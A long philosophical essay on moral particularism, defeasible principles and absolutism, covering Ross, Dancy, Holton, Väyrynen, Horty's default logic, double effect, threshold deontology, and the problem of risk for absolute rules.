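Promises made under threat are harder for Ross, because he treats fidelity as a basic duty. If they carried even a little weight, you would owe some amends for breaking them, which many philosophers deny. Ross could say that words spoken under threat don't make a promise, but then he needs an account of promising that excludes them for some reason other than that they ought not to bind. He admits that it isn't easy to say exactly what a promise is. Dancy argues against Ross by generalising from cases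 like this, where something that is normally a reason seems to carry no weight.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*, Ross thinks that pleasure taken in cruelty is bad, so a bully's enjoyment is no reason to let him carry on. This refutes the simple principle that giving people pleasure always counts in favour of an act, but not Ross's own view of beneficence, because his basic duty is to produce what is good.

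A duty that nothing could ever outweigh would cause the opposite difficulty. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* suggests that it is permissible to do slight harm to avert a disaster, but that it may never be right to kill an innocent child, however much good would follow. The paper argues that a theory like Ross's can allow for this. Other considerations could outweigh the duty not to harm in most cases but never in the gravest ones. In those cases, the good that the killing would do would still count in its favour, but never enough to justify it.

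Ross would have to change his theory to accept that killing an innocent child is always wrong. He holds that whether an act is right depends on its whole nature, whereas this principle settles the matter by one description, whatever else is true of the act. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he also rejects duties that bind whatever the consequences. He could keep his list of duties, but he would have to give up the claim that every verdict requires weighing. In *The Right and the Good*, he says we should not "in general" think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, which leaves open what to do when killing one would keep thousands alive.

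## Particularism and rules that can lose their force

When Ross wrote that the decision in a hard case rests with perception, he was borrowing from Aristotle, who thought ethics could never be exact. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says we should look for only as much exactness as a subject allows, and that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Courage usually benefits people, for example, but it has ruined some. No theory covers every case, so someone has to look at the particular case and judge it.

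Several views fit these remarks. "Keep your promises, for the most part" might mean only that keeping promises is usually right. It might also mean that a promise is always a reason to keep it but is sometimes outweighed, as Ross thought, or that a promise is usually a reason but sometimes isn't one at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether Aristotle was a particularist. He says that adultery, theft and murder are always wrong, so he didn't think that everything depends on circumstances. But he adds that their names already imply badness, so these rules give no more guidance than Aquinas's ban on "undue" killing.

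Jonathan Dancy, the British philosopher who has done the most to develop particularism, uses holism about reasons to argue that morality does not need principles.

### From holism to particularism

Dancy's *Moral Particularism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from reasons that have nothing to do with morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy holds that it is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even a weak one that your knowledge of the drug outweighs.

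Reasons for action can change sides too. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but if a law interferes in private life where it has no business, the same fact may be a reason to do it as a protest. From such examples Dancy argues roughly as follows:

1. A fact that is a reason for a belief in one situation may be no reason for it, or a reason against it, in another.
2. The same is true of ordinary reasons for action.
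3. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if moral reasons followed a logic of their own.
4. Therefore, moral reasons can vary in the same way (from 1, 2 and 3). This is holism.
5. A moral principle claims that some feature always settles whether an act is right, or at least that it always counts on the same side.
6. Therefore, nothing about reasons guarantees that there are any true moral principles (from 4 and 5).
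7. People can still recognise the reasons in a particular case and judge it correctly.
8. Therefore, sound moral judgement does not depend on principles (from 6 and 7).

Dancy's particularism allows that a few features might happen to count the same way in every case. Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, notes that particularists used to claim that no moral principles are true, and now more often claim that morality does not depend on them. Dancy thinks principles are at best crutches, and that a morally sensitive person would do better without them because they can lead her into error.

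He thinks an experienced judge knows the range of differences a feature can make, rather than a set of principles. He compares this with knowing the word "and". Someone who knew only that "and" joins two statements would be puzzled by "two and two make four", or by a parent who finds a child downstairs at midnight and asks, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers handle all these uses without looking for a core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty can see how it matters in a new situation, and can defend her view by pointing to a simpler case where it matters in a similar way.

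Holism requires a distinction between a reason and the circumstances that affect it. A defeater, in the sense holists use, undercuts a reason, as threats undercut a promise. An enabler must be present for something to be a reason. For example, a promise gives you a reason to act only if the act is permissible, so promising to poison someone gives you no reason to do it. Permissibility isn't itself a reason to act, since you have no reason to do most permissible acts. An intensifier makes a reason stronger. If a man has collapsed in the street and nobody else is near, your reason to help is that he needs it. The absence of other people strengthens that reason but isn't itself a reason to help.

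### Could the whole reason stay the same?

One way to resist holism is to count all these circumstances as part of the reason. On this view, your reason for keeping a promise is that you made an informed promise, under no threat, to do something permissible. A reason described so fully might count the same way in every case. Roger Crisp makes a similar suggestion using the names of virtues and vices. On his account, some lies are dishonest and others aren't, and when a lie is wrong, the real reason is its dishonesty, which always counts against an act.

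In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity argues against the view that a full statement of a reason includes the background conditions it depends on. Suppose someone goes to the pub because he would enjoy it. Enjoyment is no reason to do something cruel, so on the fuller view his reason must be that he would enjoy it *innocently*. Cullity replies that a reason must be able to explain why a rational person acts, and that we take normal conditions for granted when we explain something. The man's reason is simply that he would enjoy it, and the innocence of the pub is part of the normal background. Another worry is practical. If every reason included its whole background, the same reason would hardly ever occur twice, and people would seldom have the complete reason in mind when they acted.

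Cullity agrees with Dancy only in part, since he thinks that some reasons vary and others never do. This is plausible, but examples alone can't establish how many reasons are of each kind. When someone enjoys another person's pain, one philosopher sees a reason that has disappeared and another sees a small reason outweighed by a large one, though both say that the act is wrong. As Väyrynen notes, a theorist who uses such a case to support holism relies on a judgement about the point in dispute.

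Holists also have to explain why killing matters morally in a way that the colour of your shoelaces doesn't. Shoelace colour could be a reason for something in a bizarre situation, and if holism is true, killing could in principle fail to be a reason against an act. Some particularists reply that killing is a default reason, which counts unless something stops it, whereas shoelace colour counts only when something special makes it count. This reply restores much of what people wanted from principles, and the compromises between particularism and its rivals build on it.

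### Can a finite code allow for holism?

Other critics accept holism but deny that particularism follows. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), and Väyrynen, in several papers, argue that a principle can mention the defeaters as well as the reason, for example "That you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless someone got the promise by deception or threats." If this principle is true, promises are reasons in some cases and not in others, as holists say, but the principle itself has no exceptions. Dancy's argument therefore goes wrong at the fifth step, because a principle need not claim that a feature always counts the same way.

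Richard Holton, in his exchange with Cullity, uses the example of a compost heap, where worms do best at a certain level of acidity. Adding something alkaline is good for a heap that is too acid and bad for one that is already too alkaline, so the same material can count for or against depending on the heap. But we can still work out what the worms need and derive principles that mention both the heap and the material. Holton says that getting from holism to particularism also requires the claim that infinitely many considerations could matter.

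Dancy answers that if reasons vary as holism allows, it would be a "cosmic accident" for them to vary in a way that people could write down. Perhaps only deception and threats defeat a promise, but then we were lucky, and morality can't depend on luck. This would be a good reply if a code had to be a bare list. The composting example shows that it doesn't, because the worms' needs explain why acidity matters in both directions. Similarly, deception and threats might both defeat a promise because each stops a person from binding himself freely. If so, the pattern is no accident, and we could use the explanation to recognise a defeater we had never met before. McKeever and Ridge conclude that whether principles are accidents depends on what explains them, not on whether holism is true.

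The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that right acts must share a pattern. Nearly everyone agrees that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. A list that paired every complete description of a situation with the correct verdict would therefore be true, though infinitely long and useless. This leaves open whether a finite code exists. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. Jackson and his colleagues think this would be impossible unless right acts had something in common that a finite mind could pick up.

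Dancy replies that we learn many words from typical examples instead. We learn that birds typically fly and have feathers, and we count a penguin as a bird because it is similar enough, even though it can't fly. This shows that people can learn a word without finding a feature shared by everything it applies to. It is weaker evidence that nobody could write down what they have learned, because "count something as a bird if it has enough of these features" is still a rule, though a loose one.

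McKeever and Ridge argue instead from practical wisdom, the ability to judge new cases reliably. They think people could have this ability only if a limited number of features can be reasons and a limited number of circumstances can affect those reasons in regular ways. Critics answer that people acquire plenty of other knowledge without principles, and that even wise people may go wrong in utterly new circumstances. The second point seems right. If wise people are reliable only in familiar circumstances, their reliability is evidence of a pattern only in those circumstances.

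### Berker on counting in favour

Selim Berker's 2007 objection concerns what particularists can mean when they say that a reason counts in favour of an act. Suppose that reasons added up, so that your promise to meet a friend counted three units in favour of going and the bad weather counted one against. We would know what "counts in favour" meant, because adding the promise would raise the total. The rule for combining reasons could be far more complicated than addition and still give the phrase a meaning.

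Berker argues that particularists must deny that any finite rule, however complicated, determines the verdict in a case from the reasons. You could then know every reason and which side it was on without being able to derive what you should do. He thinks this turns "counts in favour" into a metaphor that nobody can explain. If particularists accept a finite rule, they are committed to many principles without exceptions.

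A particularist could explain what it means for a reason to count without appealing to the verdict. If you break a promise for a good reason, you still owe an apology, which shows without any formula that the promise counted. But this explanation works only when a defeated reason leaves behind something like a duty to apologize. If you decide against a swim because of the cold, the pleasure you gave up was a reason to swim, though you owe nobody an apology. Berker's objection also has less force against Ross, who left open whether there is a rule for weighing duties. A particularist who adopts Ross's position avoids the objection, but she can no longer claim to know that morality has no finite code.

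### A lie in a game of bluff

Several philosophers have tried to keep moral rules while accepting much of what particularists say about exceptions. Their proposals differ on why a rule gives way, and the difference is easiest to see with a harmless lie in a card game. Four friends are playing, and one says she has three kings when she has none, which the game allows.

Holton's proposal starts from a fact about deductive logic, that adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid. If "This is a lie, and lying is wrong, so this is wrong" is a good deductive argument, it should stay good when we add that the lie is a move in a game. Particularists conclude that no such argument was ever good, because we can always imagine a further fact that would reverse the verdict. Killing is wrong, but not in self-defence, and even then it is wrong if the response is out of all proportion to the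 threat. Holton replies that the facts we imagine usually don't obtain, and that an argument can include a premise saying so:

1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and that's it, you shouldn't tell it.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore, you shouldn't tell it.

"That's it" means that no true principle that applies to the case supersedes the ones in this argument. A principle supersedes another if it describes the case more fully and gives an incompatible verdict. Holton's example is killing, but the card game works in the same way. The principle "If something is a lie told as a fair move in a game, and that's it, you may tell it" supersedes the second line. The third line is therefore false, and the argument fails without any change to the rule against lying.

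Holton's position, which he calls principled particularism, is that every true moral verdict follows from some finite set of true principles together with the facts, but no single finite set of principles yields every true verdict. He compares this with Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite list of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. Gödel's result does not show that arithmetic is arbitrary or that its proofs are worthless.

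Critics have worried that the "that's it" clause makes the rules empty. The absurd principle "If something is a killing, and that's it, you *should* do it" could count as true, because whenever someone uses it in an argument, we can supersede it with a correct principle about killing that contains an idle extra condition, such as "and grass is green". "That's it" is then false, so the absurd principle never gives a wrong verdict. Holton answers that a real moral principle contains no idle conditions, though he admits he hasn't worked out the details. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, argues that the definition is also viciously circular, because it explains "that's it" in terms of superseding, and superseding in terms of principles that contain "that's it". Holton thinks we can understand the two ideas together.

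The clause also makes the rules less useful to someone who is undecided, since she can't check the third line without already knowing what else might matter. Holton accepts this, and thinks principles justify verdicts but don't provide a method for finding them. He adds that other views need such a clause too. A utilitarian who has listed the pleasures and pains an act will cause can't draw any conclusion until she adds that the list is complete.

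Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare "Lying is wrong" with "Tigers have stripes", which is true even if a few tigers have none. On their view, lying counts against an act in privileged conditions, and when it doesn't count, some departure from those conditions explains why. The card players agreed to suspend the rule during the game, but they made that agreement in circumstances where lying did count, so the exception depends on the rule. If one player had lied about what the game involved to get the others to join, the others could fairly complain.

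Holton's clause doesn't distinguish a lie that a stronger reason justifies from a lie that was never objectionable, because in each case another principle supersedes the rule. Lance and Little can distinguish them by saying that the rule has lost its point in the card game. But they treat it as a basic fact that lying counts against an act in certain conditions, and they don't explain why those conditions are privileged.

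Väyrynen tries to supply the explanation in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*. He proposes that a lie always gives you a reason not to tell it if it has whatever property makes lying something to avoid. He calls this property the normative basis of the reason. To tell whether the card player did anything wrong, we need a theory of what the property is, and Väyrynen offers two simple ones for illustration.

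| Why lying counts against an act | What follows about the bluff |
|---|---|
| It weakens trust, which benefits everybody | There is no reason against it, as long as it doesn't make people less trusting outside the game |
| The hearer is owed the truth | There is no reason against it, because the players agreed to a game in which they don't owe each other the truth |

The theories agree about an ordinary game but could disagree about an unusual one. If years of bluffing had made the four friends suspicious of everything they told each other, the first theory would imply that the bluff is objectionable, while the second would still imply that it isn't. On either theory, the same property explains both why lying is usually wrong and why bluffing in an ordinary game isn't, so nobody has to memorise a list of exceptions. Such a principle could be true even where exceptions were the norm. Väyrynen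 imagines a lawless place in which most killings are necessary self-defence. Killing could still be wrong there for the usual reason, though that reason would seldom apply.

Väyrynen's formula leaves open whether the rule against lying has any exceptions. A strict Kantian might hold that lying is wrong because it fails to respect the hearer as a rational being, and that every lie does this. Every lie then has the property that makes lying wrong, so the rule is absolute. Someone who thinks lying is wrong because it damages trust will find exceptions wherever a lie does not damage trust. People who agree on "Do not lie" can thus reach an absolute rule or a defeasible one depending on what they think makes lying wrong, which they may never have considered.

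The formula is not very informative until someone explains why the principle holds. Väyrynen accepts this but thinks that people can apply a principle while only partly understanding its basis. You may be sure that a government shouldn't censor criticism of its policies without being able to say exactly why free speech matters. A more troublesome objection is that if lying is wrong only because it betrays trust, the real principle is about trust, and "Do not lie" is just one application of it. Väyrynen replies that some reasons depend on deeper ones but are still reasons. But he allows that the deeper reason may have exceptions, since someone might deserve to be deceived. We can then ask why betraying trust is wrong, as we did with lying, and his account doesn't guarantee that these questions will lead to a principle without exceptions.

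### A promise and a rescue in default logic

The logician John Horty has shown that reasoning with rules that have exceptions can be quite exact, even though the exceptions can make the rules seem vague or arbitrary. This is a form of defeasible reasoning, in which true premises support a conclusion that further information may defeat (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2007) uses a logic of this kind to explain what reasons are and how they support actions.

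Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at noon. On the way you see a child drowning in a pond. You can save her, but then you can't meet your friend. We need two defaults, which are rules for drawing a conclusion unless something stops you:

- **Promise:** if you promised to meet someone, meet him.
- **Rescue:** if a child is in danger and you can save her, save her.

We also need a priority, which ranks Rescue above Promise. The method is to consider each set of defaults that you might adopt, and to ask which defaults would be binding if you adopted that set. There are three tests:

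1. **Triggering.** The facts, together with any conclusions you have already adopted, trigger a default when they make its "if" clause true.
2. **Conflict.** A default is in conflict when the facts and your adopted conclusions rule out what it tells you to do.
3. **Defeat.** One default defeats another when it is triggered, ranks higher and, given the facts, rules out what the other tells you to do.

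The binding defaults are those that are triggered, not in conflict and not defeated. Writing *S* for the set you adopt, *S* is stable when

*S* = Triggered(*S*) − Conflicted(*S*) − Defeated(*S*).

In other words, you have adopted exactly the defaults that are binding on someone who adopts them. With two defaults there are four sets to check:

| Set adopted | Triggered | In conflict | Defeated | Binding |
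|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Neither | Promise | Rescue |
| Promise | Both | Rescue | Promise | Neither |
| Rescue | Both | Promise | Promise | Rescue |
| Both | Both | Both | Promise | Neither |

The set you adopted is the same as the binding set only in the third row, so you should save the child. Without the priority, nothing would defeat Promise, and the second row would also be stable. You would then have two acceptable answers and no way to choose between them, as in a moral dilemma.

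Now add a fact. Your friend got the promise by fraud. He told you that he was ill and wanted company, when he really wanted to sell you worthless shares. We add a third default:

- **Fraud:** if someone got a promise from you by fraud, set Promise aside.

We also change the first test so that a default you have set aside can't be triggered. Fraud is binding because the facts trigger it and nothing opposes it. It sets Promise aside before we compare priorities. The stable set is now Rescue and Fraud.

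You save the child either way, so we have to take her out of the story to see the difference. With no child and no fraud, Promise is binding and you should go to meet your friend. If we then add the fraud back, no default supports either going or staying away, so the fraud has undercut the promise rather than outweighed it.

Horty's account also explains why you owe your friend an apology when you break an honest promise in order to save a drowning child, but not when the promise was fraudulent. On his view, a reason is the "if" clause of a triggered default. Saving the child takes priority over keeping the honest promise, but the facts still trigger the default Promise, so the promise remains a reason. A fraudulent promise isn't a reason at all.

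Further defaults can handle exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat is normally not binding, but Väyrynen suggests that it may be permissible to threaten a man into promising not to kill somebody, and that his promise may then be binding. We could add one default that sets Promise aside when there was a threat, and another that sets the first aside when the threat was meant to prevent a killing. Each new fact can reverse the previous answer, but the rules stay the same, and anyone who applies them to the same facts will get the same result.

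The example proves that a short list of exact rules can generate defeasible verdicts. It also shows that holism alone doesn't lead to particularism, since the promise is a reason in one version of the story but not in another, while the rules that determine this are finite and fully stated. A particularist can still say that no finite list would cover all of morality. The example doesn't refute her, but she needs an argument that the relevant considerations are endless, and holism doesn't provide one.

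The ranking of Rescue above Promise was also an assumption. Horty allows people to work out priorities by further defaults, so that a promise to drive someone to hospital could rank higher than a promise to meet for lunch. This suits Ross's view that how much a promise weighs depends on which promise it is, but somebody has to supply those defaults too, and the logic can't show that they are the right ones. It also can't show which defaults apply to a case until someone has described the case in the right terms. The seller in Sidgwick's example told no lies about his boat but kept quiet about the rot. The buyer's promise stands unless that silence was fraud, in which case it has no force. The calculation is exact either way, but it can't begin until someone decides whether the silence was fraud.

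## Can absolute rules survive conflict, catastrophe and risk?

Horty's method settles a conflict between two defaults by ranking one above the other. Someone who holds two absolute rules can't do this, because the lower rule would then have an exception. If every act open to her broke one of the rules, she would have to conclude that none was permissible.

### Rules that only forbid

Suppose that "never lie" and "always keep your promises" are both absolute. You promise a friend in hospital that if his mother asks, you will tell her he died without pain. At the time he is comfortable, and his doctors expect him to stay that way, but he dies in agony. When his mother asks, you must either lie or break your promise, since staying silent would also break it.

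Finnis gives the standard answer to the problem of conflict, which is that absolute rules only forbid actions, so you can obey them all at once by refraining. But "always keep your promises" can require you to act, and rewording it as "never break a promise" makes no difference, since you can still break a promise by doing nothing. An absolutist who gives this answer has to accept that breaking a promise is sometimes permissible, as Aquinas and Donagan did.

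Prohibitions can still conflict if they forbid causing certain results. Imagine a pilot whose engines fail over a city. Wherever he steers, and even if he lets go of the controls, the plane will kill somebody. "Never cause an innocent person's death" leaves him no permissible option, though he did nothing wrong by taking off. To avoid this, the absolutist needs a narrower rule, such as "never intend an innocent person's death, either as an end or as a means".

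Double effect explains when someone who obeys the narrower rule may still cause a death. In its traditional form it has four conditions:

1. The act is permissible in itself, apart from its bad effect.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The pilot may steer away from the crowded centre towards an industrial estate. Steering a plane is permissible, and he is trying to miss the crowds. The deaths on the estate do nothing to save the people in the centre, since his plan would work just as well if the estate were empty. Fewer people will also die. A bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale fails the third condition, because their deaths are his means.

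The fourth condition requires weighing, so absolutists who accept double effect judge merely foreseen deaths much as Ross would.

### Donagan on earlier wrongs

Donagan allowed that a person can end up with no permissible option. Following Aquinas, he held that in a sound moral system this happens only to someone who has already done wrong. A man who sells the same car to two buyers will wrong one of them whatever he does next. The rules are still consistent, because he could have avoided the conflict by obeying them from the start. Donagan thought such a person should choose the lesser wrong.

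The promise to the dying friend looks like a counterexample, since you made it innocently. Donagan could appeal to the tacit conditions he found in promises. If your friend could not reasonably have expected you to lie to his mother, the promise no longer binds you. This reply is plausible, but it works because circumstances can cancel the duty to keep a promise.

Donagan's treatment of the car seller also reintroduces weighing. To choose the lesser wrong, the seller has to know which wrong is less serious, and he can't learn that from a list of absolute prohibitions. Donagan confines such comparisons to people who have already done wrong, but those are the people who most often need to make them.

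Both answers face a harder test if hijackers are flying an airliner with 150 passengers towards a stadium holding 50,000 people, and a fighter pilot can shoot it down over open country. Germany passed a law that would have let the government order such an attack. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in 2006, partly because it would have treated innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others.

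The pilot can obey every prohibition by holding her fire. If she swore to defend the public, she presumably swore to do so by permissible means, so she isn't breaking her oath either. Donagan doesn't need to find an earlier wrong, because the pilot has a permissible option. But if she takes it, the passengers will die anyway, along with thousands of people in the stadium.

Double effect might permit her to fire, because she needs to destroy the plane but doesn't need anyone on board to die. Yet her missile would blow apart the cabin they are sitting in. Many people find it hard to call those deaths a side effect, just as they find it hard to believe that a surgeon can crush a baby's skull without intending to kill it. Absolutists who accept the same prohibition can therefore disagree about this case.

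So absolutists can avoid conflict between their rules, but only by limiting what the rules cover. Promises and foreseen deaths then fall under defeasible principles.

### One more person at risk

Double effect doesn't help when someone demands a killing. Suppose a general will release a plague in a city of a million people unless you shoot an innocent hostage. You would have to intend the hostage's death, so an absolutist must refuse.

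Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, defended much of the absolutist view in his 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. He argued that absolutism requires us never to commit murder, but doesn't require us to do whatever it takes to prevent it. The general would himself be murdering the people of the city. But Nagel also thought that if the benefits of breaking the prohibition were overwhelming and extremely certain, it might become impossible to keep to it. He didn't conclude that breaking it would then be right, because he suspected that every choice might be wrong. This view keeps the rule absolute, but it conflicts with Donagan's claim that someone who has done no wrong always has a permissible option.

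*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's position, called threshold deontology. Moore thinks you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if the number is large enough, you may, and perhaps must. Averting something horrible is much more likely to justify this than making people who are already comfortable even better off.

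Alexander objects that any threshold seems arbitrary. Suppose you may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999. If 999 people are in a building that is about to collapse, and you can save them only by killing an innocent man, you may not kill him. If a postman then walks into the building, you may. You would not be allowed to kill the man to save the postman alone. The postman's life matters no more than anyone else's, and the man is as innocent as before, yet he loses his protection because the postman walked in.

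One reply is that vague thresholds are common. Nobody can say which hair a man has to lose to become bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. A threshold deontologist can say that three lives are too few to override a prohibition, that a million are enough, and that there is no exact number in between at which the verdict changes. This removes the sudden effect of the postman's arrival, but it doesn't explain why a million lives should override a prohibition that three lives don't.

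*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a 2018 chapter, explains this by arguing that the more stringent obligation decides the matter both below and above the threshold. Suppose the prohibition on killing one person weighs slightly more than saving 999 lives. Those lives count, but not quite enough to outweigh the prohibition. Adding the postman's life tips the balance, though it weighs no more than any of the others.

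This also helps with cases above the threshold. Cook, who defends threshold deontology, discusses Saul Smilansky's view that the position simply becomes consequentialist there. If the prohibition stopped counting once 1,000 lives were at stake, you could kill 900 people to save 1,000. It is much more believable that the prohibition keeps its weight for each victim, so that you would need to save about 900,000 people to justify killing 900.

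A prohibition with a large but finite weight is Ross's duty not to harm with a numerical weight, so it is neither absolutism nor a compromise with it. Moore can answer Alexander's objection this way because he never claimed that the prohibition was absolute.

An absolutist's best reply is to accept the verdict and refuse to kill the hostage. This is consistent, since her rule doesn't imply that refusing will turn out well. She can add that real emergencies rarely resemble the example. Officials who want to torture a suspect usually don't know that he planted the bomb, that he will tell the truth or that they have no other way to find it. There are also reasons to keep the law strict. *Heaven*, an essay on what it could mean to call something absolutely wrong, recounts Jeremy Waldron's argument that permitting torture would corrupt the law. But the essay notes that his argument leaves open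 whether an official might be justified in torturing someone even if doing so damaged the law.

The catastrophe case is therefore evidence against an absolute rule only to the extent that we trust our judgement about the million people. Someone who trusts principles over cases, as Singer does, would have to ask whether "never intend an innocent person's death" still seems evident once she sees what it implies here. I think most people would no longer find it evident.

 

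### When guilt is only probable

Uncertainty helps the absolutist in the torture case, because it gives her a reason to doubt that the killing or torture would prevent anything. But she may also be uncertain whether an act breaks her rule. Jackson and Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that absolutists have no acceptable way of dealing with this second kind of uncertainty.

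In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes their main example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Under your moral theory, you should kill him if he is doing it on purpose but may never kill him if he doesn't know what he is doing, and you can't tell which is the case.

If an absolute rule against killing innocent people forbids shooting a man whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, the same reasoning forbids almost everything else. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that whatever you do today, there is some chance that you are breaking a promise you have forgotten. If the rule applies only when you are certain that the man is innocent, it will almost never apply, because people are almost never certain of someone's innocence.

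The obvious compromise is a threshold of confidence. Suppose you may shoot if you are at least 95 per cent sure that the skier is guilty. Now there are two skiers on separate slopes, each about to kill a different group of ten. You are 96 per cent sure that each is guilty, and the two probabilities are independent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the probability that both are guilty is

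0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216,

or about 92 per cent. If you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is nearly 8 per cent, which is over the limit. It seems that you may do each thing but not both, even though shooting one skier makes no difference to whether the other is guilty. Jackson and Smith add that a good enough marksman could kill both with one bullet. It would be strange if he had to use two.

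Criminal courts face this problem every day. If a court convicts 1,000 people, each with a 99 per cent probability of guilt, it should expect to punish about ten innocent people and is almost certain to punish at least one. Huemer argues that if it is absolutely wrong to punish an innocent person knowingly, as Anscombe held, it also seems wrong to run a system that you know will punish innocent people.

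Huemer shows that trying to keep the courts' total risk below the limit leads to absurd results. If the limit covered all courts together, each conviction would force later juries to demand stronger evidence. If it covered each juror separately, a defendant's verdict could depend on how many trials his jurors had already sat through.

Huemer extends the argument to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. His example is the view that no quantity of ordinary benefits could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If the view includes a probability threshold, a possible masterpiece takes priority over ordinary benefits only when its probability is above that threshold. Imagine you have $20,000 to give either to poor families or to two artists, at $10,000 each, and each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the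 threshold. The view implies that each grant on its own would be a mistake, because the families should come first. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so the view also implies that making both grants is right.

### Giving the rule infinite weight

If absolutists try to avoid a threshold by treating a forbidden killing as infinitely bad and choosing the act with the best expected result, they cannot distinguish large risks of killing from small ones. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor who must give a dying patient one of three drugs. All three would cure him, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the calculation ranks all three drugs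 equally.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the simple remedy of ignoring small enough chances of wrongdoing, as people do whenever they drive to the shops. Many negligible risks can add up to a large one, though. Smith proposes measuring some risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how probable it is. If it would be abnormal for the first skier to be innocent, and equally abnormal for the second, it would be no less abnormal for at least one of them to be innocent, so risks of this kind don't add up. But a court that has convicted 1,000 people still has good reason to believe that some are innocent, however abnormal each mistake would be.

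Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the problem defeats only some kinds of absolutism. He proves that a theory that judges a risky act without comparing it with the alternatives can't meet all the conditions that critics reasonably impose. It can't, for example, permit some risks, forbid others and still treat morally equivalent acts alike. A theory that does compare acts might avoid the problem, for example by forbidding any act that fails to minimise certain kinds of wrong. This would give the right answer about the three drugs. But as Jackson and Smith note, the absolutism of Kant and the Catholic tradition forbids a kind of act whatever the alternatives are. Lee-Stronach's defence therefore protects a different sort of rule from the one Anscombe had in mind.

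### Who can object to a risk?

In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch offered the most promising reply to the case of the two skiers. They argue that if the prohibition protects individuals, we should ask what each individual can object to. Each skier can complain that you are taking a 4 per cent chance of killing him while he is innocent, but he can't complain about the risk to the other. Shooting both exposes nobody to more than a 4 per cent risk of being killed while innocent, so nobody can object to an 8 per cent risk. By the same reasoning, a court may convict many people if it has strong enough evidence against each.

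This fits the thought behind many absolute rules, that we owe something to each person separately. Huemer replies that it only partly removes the paradox, because two independent acts could each put the same person at a risk just below the limit. He also thinks that it gives terrible advice in some cases. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier in a just war can end it, saving many more lives than he takes, in any of three ways:

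| Tactic | Chance that a given innocent person dies | What the limit implies |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who may be an innocent civilian | 10.1% | Absolutely forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | May be justified |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent civilians | 10% | May be justified |

If only the first and third tactics were available, the soldier would have to destroy a city to avoid a slightly larger risk to one man. A defender could add a second rule against any act that you know will kill innocent people, even if you don't know which ones. That rule would forbid the third tactic, but it would also threaten to forbid the courts again, unless one act that is sure to kill innocent people differs in some important way from a thousand acts that together are almost sure to.

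Tarsney tests whether there is such a difference with a series of small steps:

1. You may kill someone who has a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, in order to save ten people.
2. If so, 1,000 people acting separately may each do the same, with different targets.
3. If they may, you may do it 1,000 times in the course of your life.
4. If so, you may do it 1,000 times at once, by pressing 1,000 buttons.
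5. If so, you may use a master button that has the same effect as pressing all the others.
6. If so, you may press the master button even if it is the only one.
7. If so, you may press it even if exactly ten of the 1,000 targets are sure to be innocent.
8. If so, you may press it even if you know the names of those ten.

The last step permits you to kill ten people you know to be innocent in order to save 10,000, which the absolutist forbids. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least implausible option is to stop at the sixth step. You then make 1,000 acceptable choices if there are 1,000 buttons, but a single choice with far too high a risk if there is only a master button. But then whether you may press the master button depends on whether it is beside other buttons you don't intend to use.

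### Why have a threshold at all?

Tarsney also tries to help absolutists by deriving a threshold of confidence, since such a threshold can seem as arbitrary as Moore's threshold of lives. Suppose you have a ticket for a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a real promise is the best outcome, and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, going to the game is better than painting.

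If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, painting and going to the game are equally likely to turn out at least as well as a free afternoon at the game. But only painting is certain to avoid the worst outcome. However high or low you set the standard, painting is at least as likely to meet it, so you have no good reason to choose the game. If the chance that you promised is only 49 per cent, this argument no longer works, because the game has a 51 per cent chance of being at least as good as a free afternoon there and painting has only a 49 per cent chance.

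This argument derives a limit from a modest principle of rational choice, without assigning any number to the wrong of breaking a promise. But the limit is only a minimum, since no judge should convict a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. It seems natural to make the limit stricter when the wrong is more serious, but Tarsney admits that considering both seriousness and probability pushes us towards weighing them against benefits.

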